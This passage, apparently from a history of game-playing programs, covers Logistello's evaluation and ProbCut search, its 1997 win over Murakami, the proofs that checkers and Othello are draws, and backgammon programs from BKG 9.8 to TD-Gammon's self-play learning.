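Rotating and reflecting these gives 46 places on the board. To score a position, the program did the following:

1. Count the discs to find the phase of the game. There are 13 phases, from 13–16 discs up to 61–64, and each has its own tables.
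2. In each of the 46 places, read off which squares are black, white or empty.
3. Look up the value of that arrangement in the table for the pattern and phase.
4. Add the 46 values, plus a small value for parity, which depends on whether the number of empty squares is odd or even and so on who is likely to move last.

The total is an estimate of the final difference in discs.

In the three-by-three block in one corner, 0 stands for a white disc, 1 for an empty square and 2 for a black disc. If Black holds the corner and the square beside it in the top row, and the other seven squares are empty, the block reads 221111111 row by row. Read as a base-three number, this is 18,589, so the program looks up that entry directly in a table of 3^9, or 19,683, entries. Buro illustrates the next step, adding up the table values, with samples of 1.2, 0.3, −1.0 and −2.5 for the four corners of a board,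 which total −2.0. If the other 42 patterns and parity came to +5.0, the score would be +3.0, an expected win by about three discs.

These tables account for mobility only indirectly. Every move in Othello works along straight lines, so the arrangement of a line shows which moves it allows, and a good value for the arrangement reflects those moves. When Buro dropped the separate mobility measures he had been using, the program got stronger.

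### Fitting the tables

The values came from linear regression. Buro collected positions from games that Logistello had played against itself and against another program. He labeled each with the result of best play from there, or with an approximation where the true result was out of reach. The regression then found the weights that made the sum of

(result − score)²

as small as possible over all the positions. Accounts of the program put the training set at 11 million positions. Buro (2002), in *LOGISTELLO*, gives 17 million, perhaps because he kept adding to it; in July 1997 he was still generating rare positions to fill gaps in the tables.

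The eleven patterns have roughly 114,000 different arrangements, counting mirror images as one, which makes about 1.5 million table entries across 13 phases. Buro reports about 1.2 million fitted weights. The difference is probably due to arrangements that seldom or never occurred in the training games, which he left out because a weight based on two or three games mostly reflects chance.

The most important step was fitting all the weights together. Until March 1997, Logistello used the same patterns but estimated the value of each arrangement separately. A corner square belongs to six of the 46 places, so six tables could each include the full benefit of holding it, and Buro corrected for this only crudely, with a single weight for each whole pattern. The joint regression divided that benefit among the six tables.

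He tested the change in 140-game tournaments. With both versions searching to the same depth, the old evaluation won between 26% and 35% of the time. In the tests where the new version searched seven to nine plies, the old one needed two extra plies to break even. A computer would have to be about ten times as fast to gain that much from speed alone.

### ProbCut and the exact endgame

Alpha-beta search skips only lines that cannot change the choice of move. ProbCut, which Buro added in 1994, also skips lines that probably won't change it. *Multi-ProbCut Search* (Buro 2002) points out that most moves are unproductive, and a shallow search is usually enough to identify them.

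With a good evaluation function, the result of a shallow search predicts the result of a deeper one closely. Buro modeled the relationship as a straight line:

deep result = a × shallow result + b + error

He estimated a, b and the typical size of the error, σ, from many positions. In the first version, a four-ply search predicted the result of an eight-ply search. Alpha-beta search keeps a lower and an upper limit at every point, and a score outside them cannot affect the final choice. If the predicted score lay outside the limits by at least 1.5σ, the program skipped the deeper search.

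Suppose the upper limit is +6 discs, σ is 2 and the prediction is +10. The program skips the deep search if the prediction is at least +9, so it skips this one. If the errors follow a bell curve, a prediction exactly at the threshold will be wrong about 7% of the time. Despite these errors, Logistello played better with ProbCut because it could use the time saved to look deeper elsewhere. The version with ProbCut scored 74% over 70 games against the version without it, equivalent to about 180 Elo points and far too much to be luck. In 1996 Buro extended the method to several pairs of depths. Other Othello programmers found that ProbCut made their programs worse, apparently because their evaluation functions were not accurate enough for shallow searches to predict deep ones.

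By 1997 Logistello was looking 10 to 15 plies ahead along every line and 18 to 23 along selected ones. With 22 to 26 squares still empty it could determine whether the position was a win, a loss or a draw, and it had the exact margin one or two plies later. Iago had needed to wait until about 15 moves from the end. (A computation in 2023 extended this kind of certainty to the starting position, which is a draw.)

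### The match with Murakami

World champion Takeshi Murakami played Logistello in Princeton from August 4 to 7, 1997. Under the *Match Rules*, each side had two hours per game and the colors alternated. *Othello man machine match* (Althoefer, 1997) posted the scores as they came in. Logistello won all six games, 48–16, 48–16, 38–26, 55–9, 38–26 and 37–27, for a total of 264 discs to 120.

Murakami had agreed to play partly because a computer scientist had accused human players of avoiding such matches. He had studied transcripts of the program's games and hoped to win a game. Murakami (2000), in *Othello*, gives several reasons why he could not.

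The first is that people find Othello positions hard to picture. A single move can flip as many as 18 discs, in up to eight directions, and the next move may flip half of them back. In chess or shogi, a move leaves nearly all the pieces where they are. Even experienced Othello players overlook flips. Murakami was looking 10 to 15 plies ahead along a few lines, which he considers about the human limit.

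In the opening, he faced moves that Logistello had found by playing itself continuously since 1993, including some that experts had dismissed. He struggled to reach even an equal position.

The endgame was the worst part for Murakami. In the fifth game, after he played move 35, Logistello searched for about three minutes and found a guaranteed win by at least 34–30. Murakami could tell only that he seemed to be a little behind. Even if the position had been winning for him, he would have had to find about twelve correct moves in a row, which he had rarely seen anyone do. He describes a 1996 world championship game in which David Shaman, a former champion, had five empty squares left and four legal moves, one of which would have won. Shaman thought for several minutes, chose a different move and drew. Murakami says that most experienced players would have done the same.

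He told The Washington Post that he had been "like Carl Lewis competing with a motorcycle", though the newspaper printed "a car". He felt no regret because he believed he would have lost even if he had been ten times stronger.

Six games are a small sample. If two players are equal and draws are rare, a given player will win all six about once in 64 matches. Murakami therefore probably wasn't Logistello's equal, but the result gives little idea of the gap between them. A few days earlier, Logistello had beaten Tetsuya Nakajima, holder of the Japanese Meijin title, 2–0. *Tetsuya Nakajima vs. Logistello* (1997) shows that the second game was close, ending 35–29 after the program's endgame search had changed its assessment several times.

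Programmers were not surprised by the score in Princeton. In the online discussion that Althoefer had started, Jay Scott, who kept a website on machine learning in games, made an informed guess that the best programs led the best humans by about as much as Garry Kasparov led a chess player rated 2,000, which is roughly 800 points, or an expected score of 99%. But according to Althoefer, several strong players had maintained until the day before the match that humans were still better if conditions were fair and money was at stake. The result made that claim very hard to believe.

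### What the retest of BILL showed

While preparing for the match, Buro had BILL play five-minute games against versions of Logistello limited to different search depths. BILL, searching eight or nine plies on a 1997 PC, was about as strong as Logistello searching three. Buro called that level mediocre by the human standards of the day.

This seriously weakens the claims of the 1980s. BILL had beaten Iago in every test game, so Iago was presumably weaker. BILL also searched faster on the PC than it could have when Lee and Mahajan made their claim. The comparison depends on strength against programs carrying over to games against people, and "mediocre" is Buro's judgment rather than the result of games against humans. Even so, a program at that level probably could not have been the best player in the world in 1990.

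Buro offered two explanations. Human players had improved a great deal in the meantime, and the early programs' authors had used unreliable methods to measure the programs' strength. Both are probably right. Cerf says of 1980 that "we all still had a lot to learn about Othello" and that he is not in the same class as today's best players, many of whom train with programs. So Iago and BILL may have been closer to the top players of their own time than the retest suggests. But one win over Rose and a magazine review by Cerf aren't enough to show that either program was superhuman, even by 1980s standards.

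Logistello was not clearly ahead of people at first. *Tournament Results*, a page on the program's site, shows that it tied for second place with a human, Colin Springer, behind another program in a five-round open event on the Internet in 1994. Lasting superiority probably came within the next three years. The Murakami match is the first solid evidence of it. If 1997 is taken as the date, the whole crossing took at least 18 years, 17 of them after The Moor's win over Inoue. The comparable gap in checkers, from Chinook's first win over Tinsley to its clear superiority, was about four years.

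## Solving checkers and Othello

By 1997 programs played both checkers and Othello better than anyone alive, but nobody could prove how either game would end if neither side made a mistake. Solving a game means proving this result, which is called the game's value. Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw, and Hiroki Takizawa proved the same for Othello in 2023.

### Kinds of solution

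An ultra-weak solution gives the value of the starting position but no way to achieve it. In Hex, two players place stones on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that same strategy, because an extra stone is never a disadvantage. Both players would then win, which is impossible. Hex has no draws, so the first player must have a winning strategy, but the argument does not show what that strategy is.

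A weak solution gives the game's value and a strategy that secures it from the start, whatever the opponent does. A strong solution gives the value of every position that can arise, including those that follow mistakes by both players. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes a strong solution of Connect Four that covers about 4.5 trillion positions and took 47 hours to produce on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory.

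A very small game illustrates the difference. White moves first and can play A or B.

- After A, Black can play C, which ends the game in a draw, or D. After D, White can play E, which draws, or F, which wins.
- After B, Black can play G, which wins for Black, or H, which leads to a long and complicated game.

Black should answer A with C, because D would let White win. If White plays B, Black wins by replying G. White should therefore play A, and the value is a draw.

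The proof has to show that each side can get at least a draw. White plays A, and if Black replies D, White plays E. Black answers A with C and B with G. The proof leaves out F and everything after H but is still a complete weak solution. A strong solution would have to include them.

Beating every human is far easier than solving a game. A program only has to make fewer serious mistakes than its opponents in the positions people actually reach. By the mid-1990s Chinook almost never lost to masters, although it relied on estimates for most of its decisions. A proof can't rely on estimates, and it needs an answer to every legal reply, including moves no master would play.

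### The checkers proof

By the early 2000s at least five checkers programs were stronger than any human, and Chinook did not need more endgame tables to beat people. Its team resumed work in 2001 to prove what the result of the game would be with perfect play.

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) describes a proof that worked from both ends of the game. The researchers worked backward from finished games to extend the endgame databases from eight pieces to ten. These databases stored the exact results of 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. But checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, so the databases covered only one in 13 million. About a quarter of all positions have 23 pieces on the board, one fewer than at the start.

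A program called the proof-tree manager worked forward from the starting position, keeping a tree of moves and replies and choosing which positions to evaluate next. The team gave it one line of play from the checkers literature, from the first move to positions in the databases, so it would start with positions likely to matter.

The manager used proof-number search to choose positions. A proof number estimates the fewest additional positions a program must settle to prove a result. Suppose a program is trying to prove that White can at least draw, and a position has two possible moves with proof numbers 3 and 8. If it is White's turn, one good move is enough, so the position's proof number is 3. If it is Black's turn, White needs an answer to both moves, so the number is 11. The search always works next on whatever seems to need the least effort.

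The manager sent out several hundred positions at a time to other computers, which ran two programs on them. Chinook ran first, searching 17 to 23 plies deep for about 15 seconds. If it didn't find a forced win or loss, a second program spent 100 seconds on a version of proof-number search designed to use little memory. This could prove a win, a loss or a draw, or only that a player had at least a draw or at most a draw.

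When neither program produced the proof needed, the manager used Chinook's estimate to help decide what to do next. It began by treating any position with a large enough estimated advantage as won, and built a provisional proof. Then it raised the threshold, so that some of those positions had to be examined properly, and repeated this until no estimates remained in the proof. In Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, Murray Campbell of IBM called the checkers solver comparatively dumb, since chess programs such as Deep Blue used rules of thumb drawn from human play. That is a fair description of the finished proof, but the search for it relied on Chinook's estimates to choose which positions to examine.

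Players can reach the same position by different routes, and the route determines whether a later move counts as a draw by repetition. A program that stores a position as a draw may therefore be wrong to reuse that result when the position arises by another route. The project included a new algorithm to prevent this error.

#### From 300 openings to 19

The first three plies of checkers can be played in roughly 300 ways. In 2005, Kishimoto, Mueller and colleagues reported that they had proved that one opening, the White Doctor, is a draw. They expected to need about 50 more openings, but the final proof used 19.

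Black moves first and has seven possible moves. The team showed that one of them, from square 9 to square 13, leads to a draw. This required solving seven openings, one for each White reply, because Black needs an answer to all of them. For Black's other six first moves, the team only had to show that they don't win. For five of these, it used a single White reply that forced Black to capture, which left one opening to solve for each move. White could also force a capture after the sixth, but experts believed that reply lost, and early analysis supported this. The team instead used a reply that left Black seven possible moves, which required solving seven more openings.

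The stored tree has about 10^7 positions, each representing a search of about 10^7 more, so the forward search examined about 10^14. Even if none of those searches overlapped, the forward search and the databases together covered at most one in 3.6 million of the game's positions. Newspapers and websites often got this wrong. The university's own announcement, *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007), described "sifting through" 500 billion billion positions. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007) went further and described a file with full information on every legal position. That would be a strong solution, and storing it would take about 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression.

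The team computed databases from 1989 to 1996, stopped because the problem was still too hard for its computers, and started again in 2001. It finished the ten-piece databases in 2005 and the whole proof on April 27, 2007. The announcement gave the length of the project as eighteen and a half years, and ChessBase gave thirteen. Both are defensible, depending on whether the break is counted. The project used more than 200 processors at its peak in 1992 and about 50 computers in its final year.

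#### How the team caught errors

The team had found errors in its databases after the 1992 match with Marion Tinsley, so it had reason to worry about more. "I've been fanatical about checking for errors," Schaeffer told New Scientist, as Boing Boing's *Checkers mathematically solved* (2007) reported. He explained that a mistake made ten years earlier would have made all the later work wrong. The team verified each computation and checked the results for consistency, and others independently verified some of them. The team also compared the main lines with a standard book of human analysis and found errors only in the book.

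Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that an error probably wouldn't matter, because the chance that one wrong value 40 plies from the start would carry through every choice on the way back and change the final result is vanishingly small. This argument is convincing for an isolated error, such as a damaged file, but much less so for a programming bug, which could affect millions of positions in the same way. The independent checks of the databases therefore matter more than the probability argument.

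The proof shows that Tinsley could not have beaten a program with this solution, though nobody can know who would have won the 1994 match if he had not fallen ill.

### The Othello proof

*Checkers Is Solved* predicted that Othello would be the next popular game to be solved, and that it would take considerably more computing. Sixteen years later, Takizawa (2023) reported a proof in *Othello is Solved*. He did most of the work at Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that lets employees spend a fifth of their time on their own projects.

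Takizawa did not build endgame databases. Othello games are short enough that an existing program called Edax, by Richard Delorme, could work out the exact result with 36 squares still empty, given enough time. The problem was to choose which of those positions to solve:

1. Takizawa listed every position with 50 empty squares, which is the situation after ten moves. Counting mirror images and rotations as one, and leaving out positions where the player must pass, there are 2,958,551.
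2. Edax scored each of them for ten seconds on one processor core, and took longer over those that looked close to a draw.
3. From these he selected 2,587 positions. If Edax's predictions for all of them were right, the starting position had to be a draw.
4. For each of the 2,587, a program looked 14 moves further ahead, to positions with 36 empty squares. It predicted their results with Edax's evaluation function, adding a two-ply search where the score was close, and picked a set that would be enough to prove the prediction.
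5. Edax then solved the positions in that set exactly. When a result contradicted its prediction, the program replaced the prediction with the true result and chose again, until it had no unsolved positions left to ask for.

The program chose which moves to examine using the same logic as in the small game above. If a player had a winning move, the program needed to examine only that move. In a position it expected to be drawn or lost, it had to examine every move.

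In *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* ("Let's settle 'Othello is solved' in black and white", 2024), Takuto Yamana, an Othello programmer and student at the University of Tsukuba, explained why this division of the game worked. Existing programs can predict the result very accurately after ten moves and can search the last 36 moves exactly. They are less reliable in between, so Takizawa's program accepted rough predictions there and corrected them as results came in.

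All 2,587 predictions were correct. To prove them, Edax solved 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares and searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions to do so, roughly a billion for each one solved. The search covered about one in 6.6 billion of the game's roughly 10^28 positions. Takizawa gives Edax's speed as 12 million positions per second for each gigahertz of each core, so the search would take a single 3-gigahertz core about 1,300 years. He used a supercomputer made up of several clusters.

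Much of this work went into positions where one side was far ahead. These would hardly matter in a match, because a strong player would win them, but the proof still had to cover them. Some took Edax a long time, perhaps because its evaluation function is less accurate in positions that rarely occur in real games.

### Criticism and checking

The draw surprised the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. In *Othello. Solved* (2023), he wrote that an exactly even result seemed quite a coincidence, because the final margin could take many values and it matters who moves first. According to Yamana, however, Othello players had long been nearly certain that perfect play led to a draw.

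The main technical objection concerned Takizawa's changes to Edax. He needed to know only who would win, so he usually gave the program narrow limits for alpha-beta search, such as −3 to +3 discs, and let it ignore differences outside them. Edax searches a position several times, deeper each time, and uses each search to decide which moves to try first in the next. With narrow limits, the early searches might stop at a mediocre move, so Takizawa gave them wide limits. He also made Edax, when ordering moves, ignore stored results from searches that were much too shallow.

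In *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), a discussion on a chess programmers' forum, John Kominek worried that Takizawa's change to Edax might not have removed all the shortcuts that can overlook a good move. A single unsafe shortcut in the final search would invalidate the proof. Delorme replied that Edax already turns off ProbCut, the method of skipping lines that probably don't matter, when it solves a position exactly, so the change affected only the earlier searches. He then read Takizawa's code, approved it and tested it on 37 positions. The modified program searched 0.5% fewer positions and finished in 68.2 seconds instead of 69.4.

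Another participant thought these numbers were too close to show that the change helped. That seems right, but the objection is about speed. Delorme's answer about correctness is much stronger evidence, because he wrote the program and had tested its endgame search on thousands of positions. He did, however, have an obvious interest in the result.

Hardware faults are harder to rule out. Takizawa ran most of the computation on machines whose memory detects and corrects errors, and considers the result "nearly indisputable". Such memory doesn't catch the processor's calculation errors. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026), on proofs for small Go boards, estimates a risk of about one in a thousand that a defective core affected its largest run. As with checkers, though, one wrong value would probably stop affecting the results long before the calculation reached the starting position.

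Takizawa published the modified program and the raw results, so anyone can recheck individual positions. According to the Go paper, no one can do this for the best-known earlier solutions of small Go boards, whose programmers released neither code nor proof data. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the whole Othello computation, and Delorme's review of the code remains the most useful outside check.

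### From superhuman play to a solution

| | Checkers | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman play | 1994, or 1996 on stronger evidence | 1997 |
| Weak solution | 2007 | 2023 |
| Gap | 13 years, or 11 | 26 years |
| Positions in the game | 5 × 10^20 | 10^28 |
| Positions searched forward | about 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^18 |

Othello took twice as long as checkers, and the obvious explanation is its size. Its forward search was about 15,000 times as large. Othello has 20 million times as many positions, but that figure exaggerates the difference because both proofs skipped almost all of them. The Othello search would still have been far too large for Schaeffer's team in 2007, since fifty 3-gigahertz cores running at Edax's later speed would have needed 27 years.

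Hardware also determined when checkers was solved. According to IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved*, Schaeffer suspended the project because he didn't have enough processing power or memory. When the team resumed in 2001, it took one month to recompute the eight-piece databases that had originally taken seven years. The early computing therefore did very little to speed up the proof. A group that started in 2001 with Chinook's software but none of its data might have finished only a month later.

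But computing power can't explain the whole 26 years in Othello. A cluster of 5,000 cores would get through 1,300 core-years in about three months, and clusters of that size existed long before 2023. The checkers team had been working toward a solution since before Chinook was superhuman, and its databases helped with both playing and solving the game. No comparable group worked continuously on Othello after Logistello, though there were smaller efforts. Al Whinery, who co-wrote an older Othello program, commented on Fortnow's article that he had nearly solved a seven-by-eight board before he lost access to his computers. When Takizawa announced his result, Yamana was developing faster endgame searches on graphics processors, which he describes in *Parallel Game Tree Search for Complete Analysis of 8x8 Othello* (2023). An organized project could probably have solved Othello years earlier.

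### Why a perfect player may not win the most

A program with a weak solution never does worse than the value of the game, which in checkers and Othello means it never loses, but it may miss a chance to win. In the small game above, if Black blunders with D, the program may play E and draw, because the proof didn't need to include F. The checkers proof doesn't necessarily show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake, and Takizawa does not guarantee that his Othello program will take advantage of a blunder.

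He proposed a remedy in Takizawa (2024), *Semi-Strongly solved*. A semi-strong solution covers every position that can arise as long as one of the two players always makes the best move. The other player can blunder as often as they like, and the program will take advantage each time. It leaves out only positions that require mistakes by both sides, which saves an enormous amount of work:

| Positions | Weak | Semi-strong | Strong |
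|---|---|---|---|
| Othello on a six-by-six board | 1.3 billion | 43 billion | over 4.5 trillion |
| Connect Four | 96 million | 499 million | 4.5 trillion |

The strong count for six-by-six Othello is unfinished because Takizawa's computer ran out of storage after counting positions with up to 25 of the 36 squares filled. The Connect Four figures, which he added in a later version, come from a search that used the existing strong solution to choose which moves to try first, so they leave out the computation needed to find those moves. Nobody has yet produced a semi-strong solution for eight-by-eight Othello. If the ratio from the six-by-six board held, it would take about 32 times as many positions as the weak solution, or 5 × 10^19, but that is a guess from a single example.

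Even with a strong solution, a program could move from one winning position to another without ever finishing the game if the solution records only wins, losses and draws. Making progress isn't always easy, since one position in the ten-piece checkers databases takes 279 plies to win. The usual fix is to also store the number of moves to the win.

Draws are a bigger problem. Like Chinook's databases, a solution treats every drawing move as equally good, even though some are much harder for people to answer. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes many theoretical draws in that board game in which one player is one small mistake away from a lost position. It uses "ultra-strong" for a solution that also tries to improve the chances of beating a fallible opponent. That requires some idea of which mistakes opponents are likely to make, which can't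 be worked out from the rules alone.

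## Backgammon: judgment learned from self-play

Unlike Logistello, backgammon programs have had to rely on very little search. A player has an average of about 20 legal plays for each of the 21 possible rolls, so each ply multiplies the number of positions by about 420. (Lower estimates, such as 250, assume fewer legal plays per roll.) Three plies produce 74 million lines, about as many as four plies of shogi. Alpha-beta search also saves less work when a program has to average over rolls.

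A backgammon program can instead look at the 20 or so positions it could reach with its roll and pick the best one. Nearly all of its strength then depends on how well it judges a position.

### BKG 9.8

Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, a former world champion at correspondence chess, began writing a backgammon program in 1974. Berliner explains in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (1980) that he wanted to study evaluation functions. In chess he could never tell whether a good move came from the evaluation or the search, but in backgammon he could leave out the search.

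Berliner's first version used a weighted sum with constant weights, like Samuel's checkers program. A constant weight can only reflect a feature's average importance. Blocking the opponent's pieces, for example, matters a great deal until the two sides have passed each other, and not at all once they are racing home. Berliner next sorted positions into classes and gave each class its own formula, but the formulas gave inconsistent scores near the boundaries. The program would rush across a boundary if crossing raised its score, and put off crossing for as long as it could if crossing lowered it, even when that was bad play.

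His solution was to let the weights themselves change gradually:

V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ

Each F measures a feature, such as the strength of a blockade. Each A is a weight that depends on the general state of the game and changes slowly from move to move. A blockade's weight might fall gradually from 1 when the two sides' pieces are fully entangled to 0.5 when half the pieces have passed and 0 in a pure race. With this method, the program's score on a set of textbook problems rose from 45% to 66%, and its share of the points against the best commercial backgammon machine rose from 56% to 78%.

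Those machines were easy to beat. *The Computers*, a player's recollections from about 1980, describes an earlier machine that made a move that would lose it a triple game whatever its opponent rolled next.

### The match with Luigi Villa

BKG 9.8 played Luigi Villa in Monte Carlo on July 15, 1979, for a prize of $5,000. Villa had become world champion a day earlier. He had trailed 21–13 in the title match, which was played to 25, according to Robertie (1980) in *1979 Monte Carlo World Championship*.

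The match was to seven points, and a single game can be worth more than one. Under the doubling cube rule, a player may offer to double the stakes before rolling, and the opponent must either accept or concede the game at the current stakes. If the opponent accepts, only they can double next. A player who takes off every piece before the opponent has taken off any wins a gammon, which counts double.

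*Computer Backgammon* (Berliner, 1980) describes all five games. BKG won the first at doubled stakes, and one of its decisions in that game shows what a good evaluation can do without search. It had to leave a piece exposed, and it chose a spot where 13 of the 36 rolls would hit it over one where only 11 would. The safer play would have left two other pieces stranded, and the program would soon have had to expose one of them.

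In the second game Villa declined a double that the watching experts thought he should have accepted, which made the score 3–0. In the third, BKG accepted a double it should have declined. Villa was close to winning when a run of bad rolls forced him to expose pieces, and BKG hit one and won two more points. BKG conceded the fourth game when Villa doubled, cutting its lead to 5–1.

The fifth game, again at doubled stakes, came down to a race in which BKG was behind. Over the next 12 turns, BKG rolled a total of 31 more than Villa. Berliner gives the standard deviation of a single roll as 4.3, so the difference between two sets of 12 rolls has a standard deviation of about 21. A given player will be that lucky roughly once in 14 races. Even then, BKG had only about a 20% chance of winning. It rolled a double six, took off its last four pieces and won the match 7–1.

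Berliner told Villa right after the match that they both knew who was the better player. When he reviewed the games a few weeks later, he found that BKG had missed the best play in eight of its 73 nonforced decisions, while Villa had been technically correct almost every time. Berliner also gave the program Villa's 80 nonforced decisions. It made the same choice 51 times, a clearly better one once and a clearly worse one seven times. He did not feel he was a strong enough player to judge the other 21.

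A result like this was not very surprising. Berliner rated the program an advanced intermediate, and he estimated that a good intermediate player would win a seven-point match against a world-class one about a third of the time. Paul Magriel, a former world champion who had helped with the program, had put its chances at 35 to 40%. The match therefore dates the third marker, the first win over a reigning champion, but it is hardly any evidence that the program was near champion strength.

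The program also reached the second marker, beating ordinary players, in 1979. Journalists who tried it in the week before the match lost about 80% of their games, and in May an earlier version had won two matches in a tournament for intermediate players. Berliner got the first version working between 1974, when he started, and 1977, when he published a description of it.

### Neurogammon: learning from experts

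Berliner adjusted his functions by hand. He wanted the program to improve by studying its own games but wrote in 1980 that he did not yet know how to automate the tuning. Gerald Tesauro automated it in two stages, first with a program that learned from experts and then with one that learned without them.

*A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* describes a neural network that Tesauro and Terrence Sejnowski trained on a large set of positions scored by a human expert. A neural network of this kind passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and squeezes the total into a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. Because of the squeezing, the network can represent cases where the value of one feature depends on another, which a plain weighted sum can't do.

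Tesauro's next program, Neurogammon, learned from records of expert games. Its inputs were the number of pieces on each point and some features he had designed by hand. Game AI Forum's *1st Computer Olympiad, Backgammon* shows that Neurogammon beat all five opponents at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game programs. It played at the level of a strong intermediate human player.

Learning from human experts limited the program, because a program trained to copy experts also copies their mistakes. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, points out that expert opinion in backgammon had changed substantially over the previous 20 years, and that experts now rejected beliefs they had once held almost unanimously.

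### How TD-Gammon learned

TD-Gammon, which Tesauro developed at IBM from 1991, learned by playing against itself. The simplest version described the board with about 200 inputs, four for each player on each of the 24 points and a few more for pieces that were off the board or waiting to re-enter. Using several inputs per point instead of a single count made it easy for the network to distinguish a lone piece, which the opponent can hit, from a pair, which is safe.

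The inputs fed a layer of 40 units, known as hidden units because they lie between input and output, and these fed four outputs. The outputs estimated the probabilities of a single win for White, a gammon for White, a single win for Black and a gammon for Black. Triple wins are so rare that Tesauro left them out. If the four outputs are 0.40, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.10, White's equity, the average number of points White can expect to win, is

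0.40 + 2 × 0.15 − 0.35 − 2 × 0.10 = +0.15

To choose a move, the program computed the equity of every position it could reach and took the best.

Training had to deal with the fact that a game has dozens of moves but only one result. If White wins after 55 moves, it isn't obvious which of them deserve credit. Tesauro used a method by Richard Sutton called temporal difference learning, or TD(λ), which adjusts the network after every move so that each estimate comes closer to the next one:

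w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

- w(t) is the full set of weights at move t.
- Y(t) is the network's estimate for the position at move t, and Y(t+1) is its estimate for the next position.
- α is the learning rate, a small number that keeps any one move from changing the weights too much.
- ∇Y(k) is the gradient. For each weight, it gives the rate at which the estimate for position k changes as that weight increases.
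- λ is a number from 0 to 1 that controls how far back the correction reaches. At 0 it affects only the latest estimate, and at 1 it affects every earlier position equally.

Take one output, White's chance of a single win, and one weight, currently 0.250. Suppose that the estimate is 0.50 at the third position and 0.60 at the fourth, so the third estimate now looks too low by 0.10. Let α be 0.1 and λ be 0.5, and let this weight's gradients at the first three positions be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The sum is

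0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.40

and the change is 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.004, so the weight becomes 0.254. At the third position this raises the estimate by about 0.3 × 0.004, or 0.0012. That is a tiny step, but the program adjusts thousands of weights in the same way at every move of every game.

After the last move, the actual result replaces the next estimate. If White has won a single game, the target is 1 for that output and 0 for the other three. Estimates for positions near the end become accurate first, because they are closest to a known result, and then serve as targets for earlier positions.

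Samuel's checkers program had also adjusted its weights using the difference between successive scores. But it did not use the result of the game in those adjustments, and its weighted sum could not represent how features depend on each other. Tesauro later found that small values of λ worked about as well as any, so he set it to 0, which halved the computation.

### From random moves to expert play

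The weights started random, so the first games were terrible. Some lasted several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games the network had learned to hit exposed pieces, avoid exposing its own and make safe points. More sophisticated ideas took tens of thousands of games. After 200,000 games, the network with 40 hidden units was about as good as Neurogammon, although it had no hand-designed features and had never seen an expert's game. Boyan (1992) implemented the method independently in a master's thesis at Cambridge and confirmed Tesauro's results.

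Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, such as the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit, but did not specify how much each feature was worth. All the versions that played leading humans had these features. The version given only the rules reached intermediate level, so the common description of TD-Gammon as reaching expert level from the rules alone is wrong.

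From version 2.0, the program also searched ahead a little. It discarded the obviously bad moves, then averaged the results of each remaining move over the opponent's 21 possible rolls, counting each non-double twice because it is twice as likely as each double.

| Version | Year | Hidden units | Self-play games | Plies | Opponents | Games | Net points | Per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
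| 1.0 | 1991 | 80 | 300,000 | 1 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 1992 | 80 | 800,000 | 2 | Several top players at the World Cup | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 1993 | 80 | 1.5 million | 2 | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 3.1 | 1998 | 160 | Over 6 million | 3 | Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 |

TD-Gammon lost all four series, but it was never far behind, and luck with the dice could explain every margin. In the 1993 series, Robertie, a former world champion, trailed until the last game.

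The opinions of experts who studied TD-Gammon's games are more informative. Robertie put version 1.0 at 0.2 to 0.25 points per game below world-class players, and estimated that BKG would have been 0.3 to 0.4 below. By these estimates, twelve years of progress had gained about a tenth of a point or slightly more. He placed version 2.1 within a few hundredths of a point of the best players and thought it would be the favorite in a long session because it never got tired. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, considered its positional judgment "far better than mine".

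Woolsey still found it weaker in technical positions, where a person can calculate the odds, such as bringing the last pieces home past a point the opponent still holds. Chess and checkers programs usually showed the opposite pattern, calculating well but judging positions poorly.

Some accounts call Davis the world champion at the time of the 1998 match. *Memories of Malcolm* (The Gammon Press, 2020) gives his major title as the World Cup, which he won in 1996. USBGF's *American Backgammon Hall of Fame* records that he also beat TD-Gammon in 1997. In game 16 of the 1998 match, TD-Gammon wrongly redoubled the stakes to eight and lost 32 points, four times its final deficit in the match. Later analysis, which replayed positions many times with fresh dice, estimated that the redouble lost 0.9 points on average, so most of the loss was bad luck. The same kind of analysis estimated that TD-Gammon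 lost 0.05 points per game through errors in moving its pieces, while Davis lost 0.18.

### Why self-play worked

Self-play had a poor reputation before TD-Gammon. A program that plays only itself can settle into a narrow style that fails against other opponents. Tesauro gives several reasons why this didn't happen in backgammon.

The dice lead the program into a variety of positions, including ones it would never have chosen, even if it always plays the move it rates highest. They also help ensure that games end, because pieces move backward only when hit, and even random play eventually gets them all off the board. In checkers, a random player could move kings back and forth forever and never get a result to learn from. The dice also make the function easier to learn, because a small change in a backgammon position usually changes the probability of winning only a little, while in chess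 moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss.

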